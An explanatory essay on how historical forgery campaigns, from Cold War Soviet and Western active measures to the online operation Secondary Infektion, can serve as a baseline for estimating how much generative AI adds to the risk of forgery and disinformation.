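# Historical forgery campaigns as a baseline for estimating generative AI's marginal misuse risk

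## What marginal risk means and why it needs a baseline

A forgery campaign is an organised attempt to mislead a public or a government with false documents, such as letters, photographs or recordings that seem to come from someone else. The forger is usually a state or a group working for one, and hopes the people it misleads will act on the forgery. Governments ran these campaigns long before generative AI existed. During the Cold War, for instance, Soviet intelligence services planted forged letters abroad as part of what they called active measures. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio and video on request, can now do some of the same work in seconds.

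Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds. A model can write a convincing fake letter from a defence minister, but states could already do that, so demonstrating the model's ability doesn't show how much risk it adds. An assessor also needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what the same people would have managed without the model. Historical forgery campaigns are the main evidence for that estimate.

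People use several of the terms in this argument loosely, so it helps to fix them:

- A forgery is a document, image or recording that someone has made or altered so that it looks as if it came from a person or body that did not produce it.
- Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads with intent to deceive. A forgery can serve as disinformation, but plenty of disinformation appears under its real publisher's name.
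- An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what an audience believes or does.
- The baseline is what the same actor could do, and how much harm would follow, without generative AI.
- Marginal risk is the risk with generative AI minus the baseline risk.
- Uplift is how much AI raises an actor's output, success rate or effect, usually as a ratio to the baseline.

Subtracting a human baseline can greatly change the estimate of AI's effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, lists seven experiments on how far AI can influence people. In one of them, with 25,982 participants, AI-written messages shifted views on policy issues by 9 percentage points and human-written messages shifted them by 8, so the marginal effect was 1 point. Four of the seven experiments have no human comparison. One of those four found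 a shift of 12 points among 76,977 people, but nobody can calculate a marginal effect from it without a baseline.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure. They were writing about open-weight models, meaning models whose weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download. Their question was how much such models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They built on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. The procedure has six steps:

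1. Threat identification: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and different resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm already happens without the models.
3. Existing defences: establish what already holds the harm down, such as spam filters or laws, and how well it works.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: look for signs that the models do more than duplicate what people had. A language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates. A flood of material that swamps the police does not.
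5. Ease of defence: work out how defenders could respond to whatever is new, perhaps with the same models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: write down what the estimate depends on, for example a forecast of how good or how cheap models will become.

Existing risk and existing defences together make up the baseline, and an analyst can fill in both without touching a model.

Few analysts had done so. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in all but the one on child sexual abuse material. For disinformation, they scored a 2023 paper by Musser on how cheaply propagandists could produce content with language models. Musser named the threat clearly and stated the assumptions. The paper gave examples of earlier mass posting by Chinese and Russian agencies, but described their impact only by the number of posts,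 and it mentioned social media companies' defences without assessing them. It has evidence that models make content cheaper, but Kapoor and colleagues found nothing in it on whether propagandists want more content, whether the content works on real audiences, or what it costs to distribute, including maintaining user profiles and avoiding moderation. They expect distribution to cost more than writing but give no figures, so this is best taken as an informed guess.

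None of this shows that AI adds little to disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues were explicit that an incomplete analysis may still be sound, but they argued that it cannot by itself establish an increase in risk. Nearly three years later, most evaluations of open-weight models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

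Marginal risk is additional risk, as in an economist's marginal cost, and it can be very large. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo editors had long made such images possible, but a model adapted to one person's likeness lets people with no editing skill make them. The marginal risk for forgery could be low or considerable, since the existence of older forgery tools does not by itself make it small.

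The term "marginal risk" entered US policy with the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) prepared for the president. The report concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Background* chapter sets three tests for a marginal risk. The risk must be greater with open-weight models than with closed ones, and greater than with other technology, such as search engines or smaller models. It must also come from future open models and add to the risk from those already in circulation. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not justify releasing another.

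These tests suit decisions about open weights but can mislead when used for other purposes. In *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, NTIA reasoned that current open models may not make political deepfakes much worse, because closed models can already produce them. By that standard, a fake video of a president may carry almost no marginal risk, even if nobody could have made it cheaply fifteen years earlier. For forgery, the interesting comparison is between generative AI of any kind and none. That means dropping NTIA's test about open and closed weights and keeping its test about older technology.

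### The stages of an operation

NTIA also reported that researchers disagree about disinformation, much as the gaps in Musser's paper would lead one to expect. Some argue that the cost of making the material was never the bottleneck, and that the important question is whether a larger volume can overwhelm the platforms and editors between a propagandist and an audience. To make progress on this question, an assessor has to examine each part of an operation. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) does this for cyberattacks, dividing an attack into seven steps and analyzing marginal risk separately for each.

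A forgery operation has five stages. In an invented example, the state of Varsia wants to stop its neighbour Teskia from leasing a port to a third country, Orland.

- Choosing a target. Varsia's intelligence service learns that Teskia's parliament will vote on the lease in two months, and that a dozen members already suspect Orland of wanting a naval base. It decides to work on them.
- Fabrication, which is the making of the content. A forger produces a one-page letter in which Orland's defence minister promises an admiral that warships will use the port.
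- Surfacing, which is the first placing of a forgery where its target will find it. The letter reaches a small Teskian newspaper in an unsigned envelope, and the editor prints it.
- Replay, which is later republication in other outlets or countries. A foreign radio station reports the newspaper's story, websites repeat the radio report, and within a week Teskia's largest daily is writing about "the Orland letter".
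- Effect, which is whatever the target then believes or does. Six members quote the letter in the debate and parliament postpones the vote.

Detection means establishing that the letter is a forgery, and it can happen at almost any point. For example, the first editor might notice something odd about the letterhead. Debunking is the separate step of telling the public or the target, and it may happen after the vote or not at all.

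The most useful distinction is between fabrication and delivery. Delivery is everything else the operation needs, including surfacing and replay: accounts, outlets, agents, placement and amplification. Suppose the letter took Varsia's forger three days and the rest of the operation took the service two months. A model that writes the letter in a minute saves three days, but the service still has to get the letter to an editor who will print it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says of manipulation in general that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. The report gives this as one of several theoretical reasons why AI manipulation may work less well in the world than in the laboratory, so an assessor should treat it as tentative.

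Separating fabrication from delivery does not automatically produce a low estimate of AI's marginal risk. AI can also help with delivery, for instance by running the accounts that repeat the story. Easier fabrication might also substitute for delivery. If Varsia can produce twenty plausible letters instead of one, one of them may reach a careless editor. Or editors may compare notes and stop printing letters from Orland altogether. It seems hard to determine which would happen without evidence.

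### Three choices that fix a baseline

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate a baseline by working through a scenario as it would run without language models. They estimate how many actors would try, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does, relying heavily on base rates (how often something has happened in the past) and historical cases. In a small test of whether an outsider can catch a bad baseline, they falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, in a field with good incident data, and forgery has thinner records, but the result suggests that someone who knows the cases can tell a wrong baseline from a reasonable one.

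The assessor first has to choose an actor, an earlier technology and an outcome. Many disagreements about AI and disinformation are probably disagreements about these choices.

Marginal risk depends first on the actor. In this made-up example, Varsia's service has forgers and contacts, and its chance of getting the vote postponed is 20 per cent without AI and 22 per cent with it. For four Teskian activists who hate the lease and cannot write Orland's language, the chance might rise from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. The activists get a tenfold uplift and the service an uplift of 1.1, but the marginal risk is 2 percentage points for the service and 0.9 for the activists. An assessor who reports only uplift would therefore rank this one group above the service, even though the service adds more risk. Three such groups, however, would together add about 2.7 points, more than the service, so it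 matters that Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors separately from the chance that any one of them succeeds.

The earlier technology matters as much. Here is what Varsia's forger could already do with each of five older aids, and what a model would still add:

| Earlier technology | What the forger already had | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | An official-looking page, given the right machine and paper | Wording, layout and speed |
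| Photocopier | A copy that hides pasted joins | Wording and speed |
| Photo editor | A letterhead and signature from a scan | Mostly wording |
| Web search | The minister's real titles, habits and diary | Fluent prose that uses them |
| Hired writers | Good prose in the right language | Speed, lower pay, and fewer people who might talk |

A generative model looks like a major advance when compared with a typewriter, but more like a way to save on wages when compared with a good hired writer with a photo editor. Studies of weapons and cyber risks usually use internet search as the baseline, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Search alone is too weak a baseline for state forgery, because intelligence services also had staff.

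Last year's AI model could also serve as the earlier technology, but the sources conflict on this. NTIA's test for future models uses existing open models as the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this a "slippery slope", since each release can look acceptable next to the one before. If five successive models each raise the number of convincing forgeries by 10 per cent, no single step looks alarming, but the total rise is 61 per cent. NTIA's baseline makes sense for a government deciding whether to restrict the next release, because nobody can recall the models already out. Estimating what generative AI as a whole has added requires a comparison with no generative AI at all. Photo editors and the market for hired writers would have kept improving without it, so a case from 1980, or even 2015, needs adjusting before it can represent what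 Varsia could do today without a model.

The estimate of marginal risk also depends on which outcome the assessor measures. If the assessor counts convincing letters per month, AI may multiply Varsia's result by a hundred. If the assessor counts how many people saw the letter, the gain is smaller, because that depends on the newspaper and the radio station. If the outcome is a postponed vote, the gain may be close to nothing, because parliament can postpone the vote only once and one good letter was enough. The gain could even be negative if many fakes make Teskia's editors more careful.

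Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish kinds of uplift that also apply to forgery. Efficacy uplift is a better chance that an attempt succeeds, so the editor is more likely to believe the letter. Volume uplift is more attempts. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims, such as the national daily instead of the small newspaper. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated one scenario for the paper, and their estimates varied far more for quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than for probabilities of success. If forgery is similar, assessors will disagree most about volume, which is also the outcome that easier fabrication changes most directly.

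## Forgeries made before the internet: building the case record

Counting what states forged before AI should settle some of the disagreement about volume. The Cold War is the best period to count because forgers worked for four decades with typewriters, scissors and later photocopiers, and officials, defectors and historians have since described many of the results. Many totals have been published, but they differ considerably, mostly because their compilers defined a case differently.

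### What counts as a case

Fryxell's *Psywar by Forgery*, a secret CIA study that the agency released in 1995, covers forgeries that the Soviet bloc and China circulated internationally between 1957 and the middle of 1959. Fryxell found 18 that had appeared in facsimile, so that readers could see at least part of the supposed document. In another 14 cases, a newspaper or radio station quoted a document without showing it or only reported that one existed. Of the 32 in total, 25 belonged to nine series and seven stood alone, which makes 16 campaigns if each series and each standalone forgery counts as one.

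The 18 matter most for estimating what AI adds because somebody had to make them look like real documents, while the others took less work. *Blitz*, a Bombay weekly that Fryxell describes as Soviet-controlled, reported a letter in which the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek warned President Eisenhower that every third soldier in the Nationalist army was disloyal. *Blitz* never produced the letter, and it may never have existed. If nobody wrote it, a model would have saved the forger no work. But a model could now write the missing letter with almost no effort, which is a reason to keep these cases on a separate list instead of discarding them.

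A workable rule is to give each distinct document one entry, file every later appearance under that entry, and link documents from the same campaign. A document whose content is true still counts as a forgery if its stated source is fake. *Active Measures*, Rid's (2020) history of disinformation, describes a pamphlet about lynchings in the United States that the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service) distributed in more than a dozen African countries in 1960. The lynchings had happened, but the KGB had invented the African American activist group named as the publisher.

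### What to write down

The US International Communication Agency, which ran American public diplomacy, issued ten useful case sheets in February 1982 as part of a report called *Forgeries of U.S. Documents*, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) folder. Its staff described each forgery's content, purpose, surfacing and format. They were writing for embassy press officers, who needed to recognise the next forgery. An assessor has a different job and needs six things:

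- Sponsor, with a note of how anyone knows. In July 1957 a French official in West Germany received a letter in which an American diplomat seemed to recommend supporting German ultranationalists. Fryxell could tie it to East German intelligence because the forgers had typed it on a machine they used for other propaganda.
- Document type, and how much of the document is genuine. The type can be anything from a one-page letter to a whole newspaper.
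- Surfacing: the date, the place, the channel and the first recipients. In June 1958 the Czechoslovak service forged an entire issue of *Ceske Slovo*, an émigré newspaper in Munich, and mailed it to the paper's own subscribers. It had stolen one of the mailing lists by burgling the newspaper's offices.
- Replay, separating outlets that the sponsor controlled from those it did not. A forged letter from Nelson Rockefeller to Eisenhower, together with a companion memorandum, eventually had more than a hundred known replays. Some 80 per cent of them were Moscow's own broadcasts.
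- Detection: who established that the document was a forgery, when, and whom they told. Belgian ministers who received a forged US Air Force letter around the end of 1978 suspected it immediately and never released it, so detection came without any public debunking.
- Outcome, meaning what the target did because of the forgery. This entry will often be "unknown", and an assessor should resist changing that to "no effect".

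### Where the cases come from

The public record starts with Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, whose testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 June 1961 was printed by the Senate as *Communist forgeries* (1961). The State Department reported in *Soviet Active Measures* (1983), a note on forgeries, that officials identified 31 forged documents at the hearing. Walton (2020), in *Inside the disinformation forever war*, gives the number as 32 and says that the CIA had found them over the previous four years.

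This is probably not Fryxell's list of 32, which stopped in mid-1959. Fryxell noted two new forgeries between March 1959 and May 1960, then about one a month until the American election that November. Fryxell's way of counting would have given a total close to forty by the time Helms spoke.

The House Intelligence Committee held two more sets of hearings. The first, held in February 1980 and published as *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (245 pages), included a CIA study of forgeries. The second, held in July 1982, was published as *Soviet active measures* (337 pages). Between the two, the State Department released *Soviet Active Measures* (1981), the first publication of a working group on Soviet covert influence. By the time of *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), the group had members from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency,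 the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

The International Communication Agency gave the only rates that cover the whole period, and they include only forged American documents:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fryxell | 1957 to mid-1959 | Communist forgeries in facsimile | 18 |
| Fryxell | 1957 to mid-1959 | The same, plus documents quoted or merely alleged | 32 |
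| Helms | The four years to mid-1961 | Communist forgeries shown to the Senate | 31 or 32 |
| International Communication Agency | 1945 to 1975 | Detected forgeries of US documents | 3 to 4 a year |
| International Communication Agency | Height of détente, early 1970s | Soviet forgeries | "very few" |
| International Communication Agency | 1976 to early 1982 | Known forgeries of US documents | About double the earlier rate |

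Three to four a year over 31 years makes roughly 93 to 124 documents. Doubling the rate gives six to eight a year after 1976, which fits the eight new forgeries the State Department described for 1982. Fryxell's 18 facsimiles in two and a half years work out at about seven a year, so the late 1970s look more like a return to the pace of the late 1950s than the surge officials described in the early 1980s. The comparison is rough, because Fryxell also counted forged German, Israeli and Rhodesian documents. Restricting a list to American documents can omit relevant cases. In March 1983, according to a US government chronology in the Reagan Library, Ghana relied on a forged West German document to accuse the United States of plotting a coup.

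The rate of forgery also depended on politics. Fryxell's figures imply a sevenfold rise in output within months of the failed East–West summit of May 1960. Détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, seems to have had the opposite effect. Tsuboya (壷屋, 2025), in *分断戦略としての偽情報* ("Disinformation as a Wedge Strategy"), a Japanese naval staff college study, concludes that the Soviet services almost stopped such work for a time and resumed it in 1976. This suggests that the drop wasn't only a result of American officials looking less hard, or publicising less, while relations were good. A rate from a calm year is therefore a poor baseline for a tense one.

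Two other kinds of source come from the forgers' side. One is defectors, who could describe operations that no target had noticed, but there were very few of them. At the 1982 hearing, whose transcript is in the Reagan Library, a House member pointed out that only two people who had run active measures were available to the committee. They were Stanislav Levchenko, who had worked for the KGB in Tokyo, and Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected in 1968 and so could have no first-hand knowledge of later operations.

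Archives that opened after 1990 cover more, but they also have gaps. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly copied files and brought his notes to the West. One note concerns a secret Chilean document that an Austrian communist newspaper printed in 1977. The Wilson Center, which publishes the material, notes that Mitrokhin didn't say whether the document was authentic. Tsuboya cites research suggesting that Czechoslovak intelligence may have destroyed some of its records before the communist government fell.

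### Field Manual 30-31B

The US Army field manual FM 30-31, on intelligence in what the Army called stability operations, was real, as was its supplement, FM 30-31A. FM 30-31B was a forgery. According to Macbain (1981), a US Navy commander writing in the magazine *The Retired Officer*, a communist agent had obtained a copy of FM 30-31A signed by General William Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff. The forgers kept the signature, matched the typeface and wrote new contents, which instructed Army intelligence officers in how to subvert officials of allied countries. The passage most useful to the forgers recommended using extreme left-wing groups to protect American interests wherever communists seemed close to entering a friendly government.

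The manual had very little effect for three years. In March 1975 the Turkish newspaper *Baris* mentioned it without printing a facsimile. In September 1976 somebody left a photocopy on the notice board of the Philippine embassy in Bangkok, with a letter to President Marcos from an anonymous "concerned citizen" who claimed to belong to an American group opposed to excessive military involvement abroad. This attracted little attention, and according to the State Department it led to the forgery's exposure. (The Department dates the episode to 1975, but the covering letter it reproduces is dated 1976.) The Spanish publications *El País* and *El Triunfo* printed the manual on 18 and 23 September 1978. The International Communication Agency attributed their publication of it to a Spanish communist and a Cuban intelligence officer.

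By then, events in Italy had made the manual useful. On 16 March 1978 the Red Brigades, a far-left group, kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister who was negotiating to bring the Italian Communist Party into the governing majority. His body was found on 9 May. Macbain recounts that Radio Moscow blamed reactionaries on the day of the kidnapping. Two days later it quoted a French communist newspaper on the supposed role of secret services connected with a NATO base in Naples, and soon a Moscow commentator named the CIA.

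The Soviet services had a motive for pushing this story. Tsuboya, drawing on the 1980 hearing, reports that Western newspapers at first assumed the Red Brigades had Soviet connections, and that Italians were hearing rumours of training in Czechoslovakia.

The accusation against the CIA was about six months old when the manual appeared in Spain. Soviet media could then cite what looked like American instructions for such a crime, and they stressed that a capitalist country's newspaper had published them. The CIA told Congress that a few Italian papers questioned the story but many did not. Several governments asked Washington whether the manual was real. The story reappeared in the Netherlands, Greece, Portugal and Mozambique, and in the United States in 1979. Propagandists used the manual again after the Red Brigades kidnapped an American general, James Dozier, and a Maltese newspaper ran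 an article on the manual in January 1982.

Tsuboya points out that primary sources give details for only Turkey, the Philippines, Spain and Italy, out of the some 20 countries where the manual is usually said to have surfaced. In some of the others, a newspaper seems to have picked up the story without Soviet help, and Tsuboya leaves those cases out of the analysis. The record for FM 30-31B should therefore list one fabrication, perhaps four operations with decent evidence, and about 20 replays of uncertain sponsorship. The text was at least three years old when it had its greatest success.

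There is strong evidence that the manual is a forgery, although the Swiss historian Daniele Ganser has argued that nobody can rule out its authenticity. It is stamped "Top Secret", a classification that, according to Macbain, no Army field manual ever had. Tsuboya adds that the Army writes field manuals for wide distribution, and that the CIA would be unlikely to take orders from an Army handbook. Perhaps the best evidence is a set of internal papers, released under the US freedom of information law, in which the Army's intelligence command denied that the manual was genuine. These papers are more convincing than a public denial because officials had much less reason to keep up a pretence among themselves than in front of Congress.

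### The "Holocaust" war plans

The "Holocaust" documents, as officials called them, are harder to classify because part of the material was real. They purported to be American war plans for Europe, with lists of nuclear targets that included the territory of NATO allies. The International Communication Agency described them as fabricated or altered versions of plans from the early 1960s. It said that Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant imprisoned for espionage in 1965, had passed at least some of the documents to the Soviet Union.

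The Norwegian magazine *Orientering* first published the U.S. war plans in 1967. Over the next four years, someone sent some or all of them to newspapers and magazines in at least ten West European countries. What looks like the same material reached the West German magazine *Stern*, as The Press reported in *Secret U.S. War Plans In Mail* (1969). The anonymous sender claimed to be a friend of a General Wendland, who had supposedly wanted the plans published after his suicide. *Stern* said that Wendland could not have known about the plans, but that an American military spokesman had confirmed the documents were genuine.

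The papers reappeared in June 1980, about when the British government announced where it would base American cruise missiles. They came as a pamphlet, *Holocaust Again for Europe*, mailed from the London area without a return address. During 1981 it appeared in seven countries, from Norway to Malta, and in December 1982 it prompted questions in the city council of Graz, Austria. The State Department counted more than 20 reappearances of the papers since 1967, and noted that three doctors had written to Finland's largest newspaper in September 1982 believing the papers were authentic.

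An assessor should enter this as a mixed case. Neither agency separated the genuine pages from the altered ones, and both worked for governments that had an interest in calling the whole collection false. If the spokesman whom *Stern* quoted was right, at least one batch may have been a leak of only genuine pages under a false sender's name. Rid, retelling Bittman's stories, also writes of war plans that were "leaked". Either way, most of the pamphlet's value came from a sergeant with access to secret files. A language model could have helped with the alterations, but not with obtaining the plans.

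### Forgeries by Western governments

Almost everything above comes from the American government, which was the main target of the forgeries and had its own reasons for publicising them. It treated the 1961 hearing as material for persuading foreigners. The Senate Rules Committee reported on printing translations of the hearing (1961), and the government printer issued an Italian edition of Helms's testimony (1962). These motives don't make the cases false, but officials who collect forgeries against their own country won't collect the ones their country makes.

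In December 1985 Herbert Romerstein, the US Information Agency's expert on Soviet disinformation, told two newspaper columnists that the American government had no concept of political forgery. He said he had seen letters forged in the names of Reagan, Ford and Carter but never one in the name of Andropov or Gorbachev, and concluded, "Nobody else does it" (Anderson and Van Atta, 1985, *KGB's Attempts at Political Forgery*).

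The historical evidence contradicts it. Walton's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) lists these cases among others:

- Early in the Second World War, British intelligence forged documents to help bring the United States into the war.
- In 1948 the CIA forged documents to make Italian socialist candidates look like communists.
- MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, sabotaged boats that were to carry Jewish refugees to Palestine, then forged documents in which an invented pro-Soviet Arab group took responsibility.
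- After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the CIA planted newspaper stories with a Soviet military seal on them, announcing "invasion day celebrations" at Soviet embassies.

A CIA team also made about the closest thing in the Cold War record to a deepfake, a sex film with an actor who resembled Indonesia's president, Sukarno. The team intended to use it to embarrass and blackmail Sukarno, but the plan failed.

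The CIA did much of its forging in divided Berlin. Rid describes two operations there. One was LC-Cassock, a publishing front. The other was the Kampfgruppe gegen Unmenschlichkeit (Fighting Group against Inhumanity), which sent forged official letters into East Germany. Britain's Information Research Department, a Foreign Office unit that Walton says had 300 staff at its peak, is better known for publishing factual material against communism. The historian Rory Cormac has shown from declassified files that it also forged material, for instance by issuing statements in the name of the Soviet news agency Novosti.

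Romerstein was probably thinking of the 1980s, and for that decade the claim is closer to the truth. Rid argues that in the 1950s the CIA was at least as good at this work as the Soviet services, and that the United States gave it up almost completely around 1961. *What's Old Is New Again* goes further and describes Western forgery as a tactical aid to particular covert actions, and Soviet disinformation as a strategy for destabilising whole societies. Both may be right about the general pattern. But Romerstein's argument that he never saw a forged Andropov letter is weak, because a Western forgery aimed at Moscow or Kabul would end up in the target's files, where an American official who tracked Soviet forgeries would be unlikely to see it.

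These cases belong in the record because generative AI is available to every government. They also show what skilled intelligence services achieved without AI against police states, which had no free press to repeat a forgery.

### The forgeries nobody caught

The counts in this section include only detected forgeries. Bittman estimated for Rid that there were more than ten thousand disinformation operations during the Cold War, while the International Communication Agency's rate implies about a hundred American forgeries from 1945 to 1975. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because many of Bittman's operations involved no forged document and many had other targets. Still, the list of detected forgeries is very likely far from complete.

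Forgeries missing from the record probably differ from the known ones. The KGB used the term "silent" measures for operations that reached their targets without publicity. Rid thinks some of these worked better without it, because a private victim can't draw on other people's scepticism. The State Department noted that the supposed author of a privately circulated forgery often never gets the chance to deny it. This suggests that the record misses successes, but it must also miss failures, such as a letter that an editor dismissed and threw away. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the success rate among detected forgeries could be too low or too high as a baseline.

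Fryxell thought that other single forgeries had doubtless escaped notice, but that the list of nine international series was "probably fairly complete". That is a sensible guess, because a document that a dozen radio stations repeat is hard to miss.

There is a standard way to estimate what two incomplete lists have both missed. Biologists use it to count fish, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. For forgeries, list A could be the cases that Western governments detected, and list B the cases in the files of the service that made them. The estimate is:

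total ≈ (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

No published study seems to have compared a list of the Cold War forgeries that Western governments caught with a list of those in the files, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the first list has 60 forgeries, the second has 40, and 20 appear on both. Western governments then caught 20 of the 40 in the files, or half. If they caught half of all forgeries, there were about 120 in total. The two lists together contain 80 different forgeries, so about 40 are missing from both.

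Going from "half of list B" to "half of everything" assumes that being on one list makes a forgery no more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for Cold War forgeries, most obviously because the lists borrow from each other. The International Communication Agency wrote its 1982 report with guidance from the State Department and the CIA, and referred readers to the 1980 hearing for more examples. Press reports that look independent can also draw on the same sources. According to a CIA file, a *Newsweek* article on "dirty tricks" gave the impression of an interview with a CIA officer, but agency staff concluded that it came almost entirely from the open hearings of February 1980. Comparing any two of these sources would show a large overlap and falsely suggest that hardly any forgeries are missing.

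Using an archive for list B only partly helps, because defectors brought out some of the same cases and a historian who opens the files will probably look first for forgeries that are already famous. Rid remarks that historians have studied a few episodes closely, such as the Zinoviev letter of 1924 and the AIDS hoax of the 1980s, but most operations have been forgotten.

Even two teams that never spoke to each other could go wrong, because some forgeries are easier to find than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service made 100 forgeries for the press and 300 that it slipped quietly to officials:

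| | Press forgeries | Quiet forgeries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| On list A | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| On list B | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| On both lists | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Estimate | 100 | 300 | 194 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group separately. Applied to all the cases at once, it gives 194, less than half of the true total, because both lists consist mainly of the same noisy press forgeries. An assessor should therefore divide the cases by type before estimating, which is another reason to record surfacing and replay for every entry. Dividing them leaves a very small overlap for the quiet group, so chance can change that group's estimate a lot. Three quiet forgeries appeared on both lists, but the estimate would have been 450 with two and 180 with five.

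Some errors raise the estimate instead. An archive may file a forgery under a code name that nobody connects with the Western description, and each missed match shrinks the overlap between the lists. In the first invented example, failing to recognise five of the 20 shared cases would raise the estimate from 120 to 160. A genuine document that a government wrongly called a forgery has a similar effect, because it lengthens list A and can't appear in the forgers' files. The lists must also cover the same years, sponsors and targets.

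## Forgeries spread online before generative AI, 2014 to 2022

From about 2014 to 2022, forgers had web search, photo editors, free blogging platforms and cheap domain names, but did not yet rely on language models. An assessor has to adjust these cases much less than a case from 1957 before using them as a baseline. Investigators have also documented them better, because a forger who posts online usually leaves a copy, a time stamp and an account name.

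Much of the research on these years took as its model the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose paid staff posted as ordinary Americans around the 2016 US election. Cardiff University (2023) pointed out that other persistent and well-funded operations worked quite differently. The operations below relied on forged documents, copied websites or hacked websites, which makes them more like the Cold War cases.

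### Secondary Infektion

In May 2019 Facebook exposed a small group of fake accounts and attributed them to people in Russia. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, followed the leads to dozens of other platforms and published *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019). The name alludes to the Soviet AIDS hoax of the 1980s. A year later Graphika, a company that analyses social media, published the fullest account, *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020). It traced at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms and forums, dating from January 2014 to early 2020.

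Researchers concluded that a single organisation in Russia ran the operation, but could not tell which. Their evidence included Facebook's technical findings, language errors typical of Russian speakers, and the choice of targets. For example, the operators began attacking Turkey online a week after it shot down a Russian jet in November 2015.

The method hardly changed after 2016. The operators made an image of a supposedly leaked document, wrote an article around it that claimed to reveal a diplomatic scandal, and posted the article from a new account, which they then abandoned. Other new accounts posted translations. In June 2018 they forged a letter from the head of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, accusing Britain of pressing its allies to say that only Russia could have poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal. They signed it "Jan-Olof Lindt", misspelling the surname of the agency's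 real head, Lind. The article was posted at least eleven times, on six English-language sites on 4 June, two Spanish-language sites the next day, and three Ukrainian-language sites on 21 June.

Posting took very little time. One Reddit account published its only post less than 14 minutes after being created, and an account on a German forum about China was active for seven minutes.

Forged letters were the most common type, but the operators also faked emails, tweets, petitions and news articles. One image from September 2018 was a screenshot of a Reddit page containing a screenshot of a *Daily Mirror* article, and neither the page nor the article existed. The forgeries were often poorly made. The forgers put new text into a screenshot of a blog post by the Swedish politician Carl Bildt but left the old headline, about Syria, in place. Another letter misspelled the Spanish foreign minister's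 name in the signature block.

Nimmo and colleagues found some 250 images that the operators had planted, and suspected that almost all of them were forgeries. That is about 40 a year from one operation, compared with Fryxell's figure of about seven a year for the whole Soviet bloc and China in the late 1950s. Old forum posts are easier to find than old newspapers, so the true growth is probably less than sixfold. Still, the number of forgeries seems to have risen several times over before anyone used a language model.

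Nimmo and colleagues found almost no measurable engagement, meaning shares, likes or positive replies, across six years of the operation's posts. Some readers mocked the stories or called the posters Russian trolls. The few outlets that picked up the stories were conspiracy websites and Russian state media. In May 2015 the operators forged a letter in which the speaker of Ukraine's parliament lobbied for President Poroshenko to win the Nobel Peace Prize. The British conspiracy theorist David Icke repeated the story, a writer on the Canadian site Global Research treated the letter as genuine, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik then ran the story in English, Italian and Turkish. The English and Turkish versions mentioned that Ukraine's government had called the letter a fake.

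The two most likely explanations for the campaign's failure imply very different amounts of uplift from AI. One is bad writing. The text in every language except Russian had errors that no native speaker would make, but it was too fluent to be machine translation, so the organisation probably had human writers for at least seven languages. Nimmo and colleagues thought the errors were one probable reason the material failed outside Russian. A current model would remove the errors and most of the need for human writers.

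The other explanation is that the operators created a new account for every post, so they started with no followers each time. Many Reddit communities automatically rejected the posts because the accounts were too new, before anyone there could notice the grammar. The operators kept posting in the same way.

"The Blue Man", a persona nicknamed for its blue-tinted profile picture of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, wrote at least 226 posts in fluent, sarcastic Russian and did attract comments. It had both good prose and a lasting account, so it is unclear which of them helped. The automatic rejections suggest that the accounts were the bigger problem, in which case better prose alone would have changed little. A model could also have maintained a hundred such personas with little effort. But the operators dropped most of their lasting personas in mid-2016, possibly because such accounts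 are easier to trace, and making posts easier to write does not remove that risk.

Nimmo and colleagues also wondered whether the operators worked to production quotas and did not care about engagement. If so, AI would have given them more posts and perhaps nothing else.

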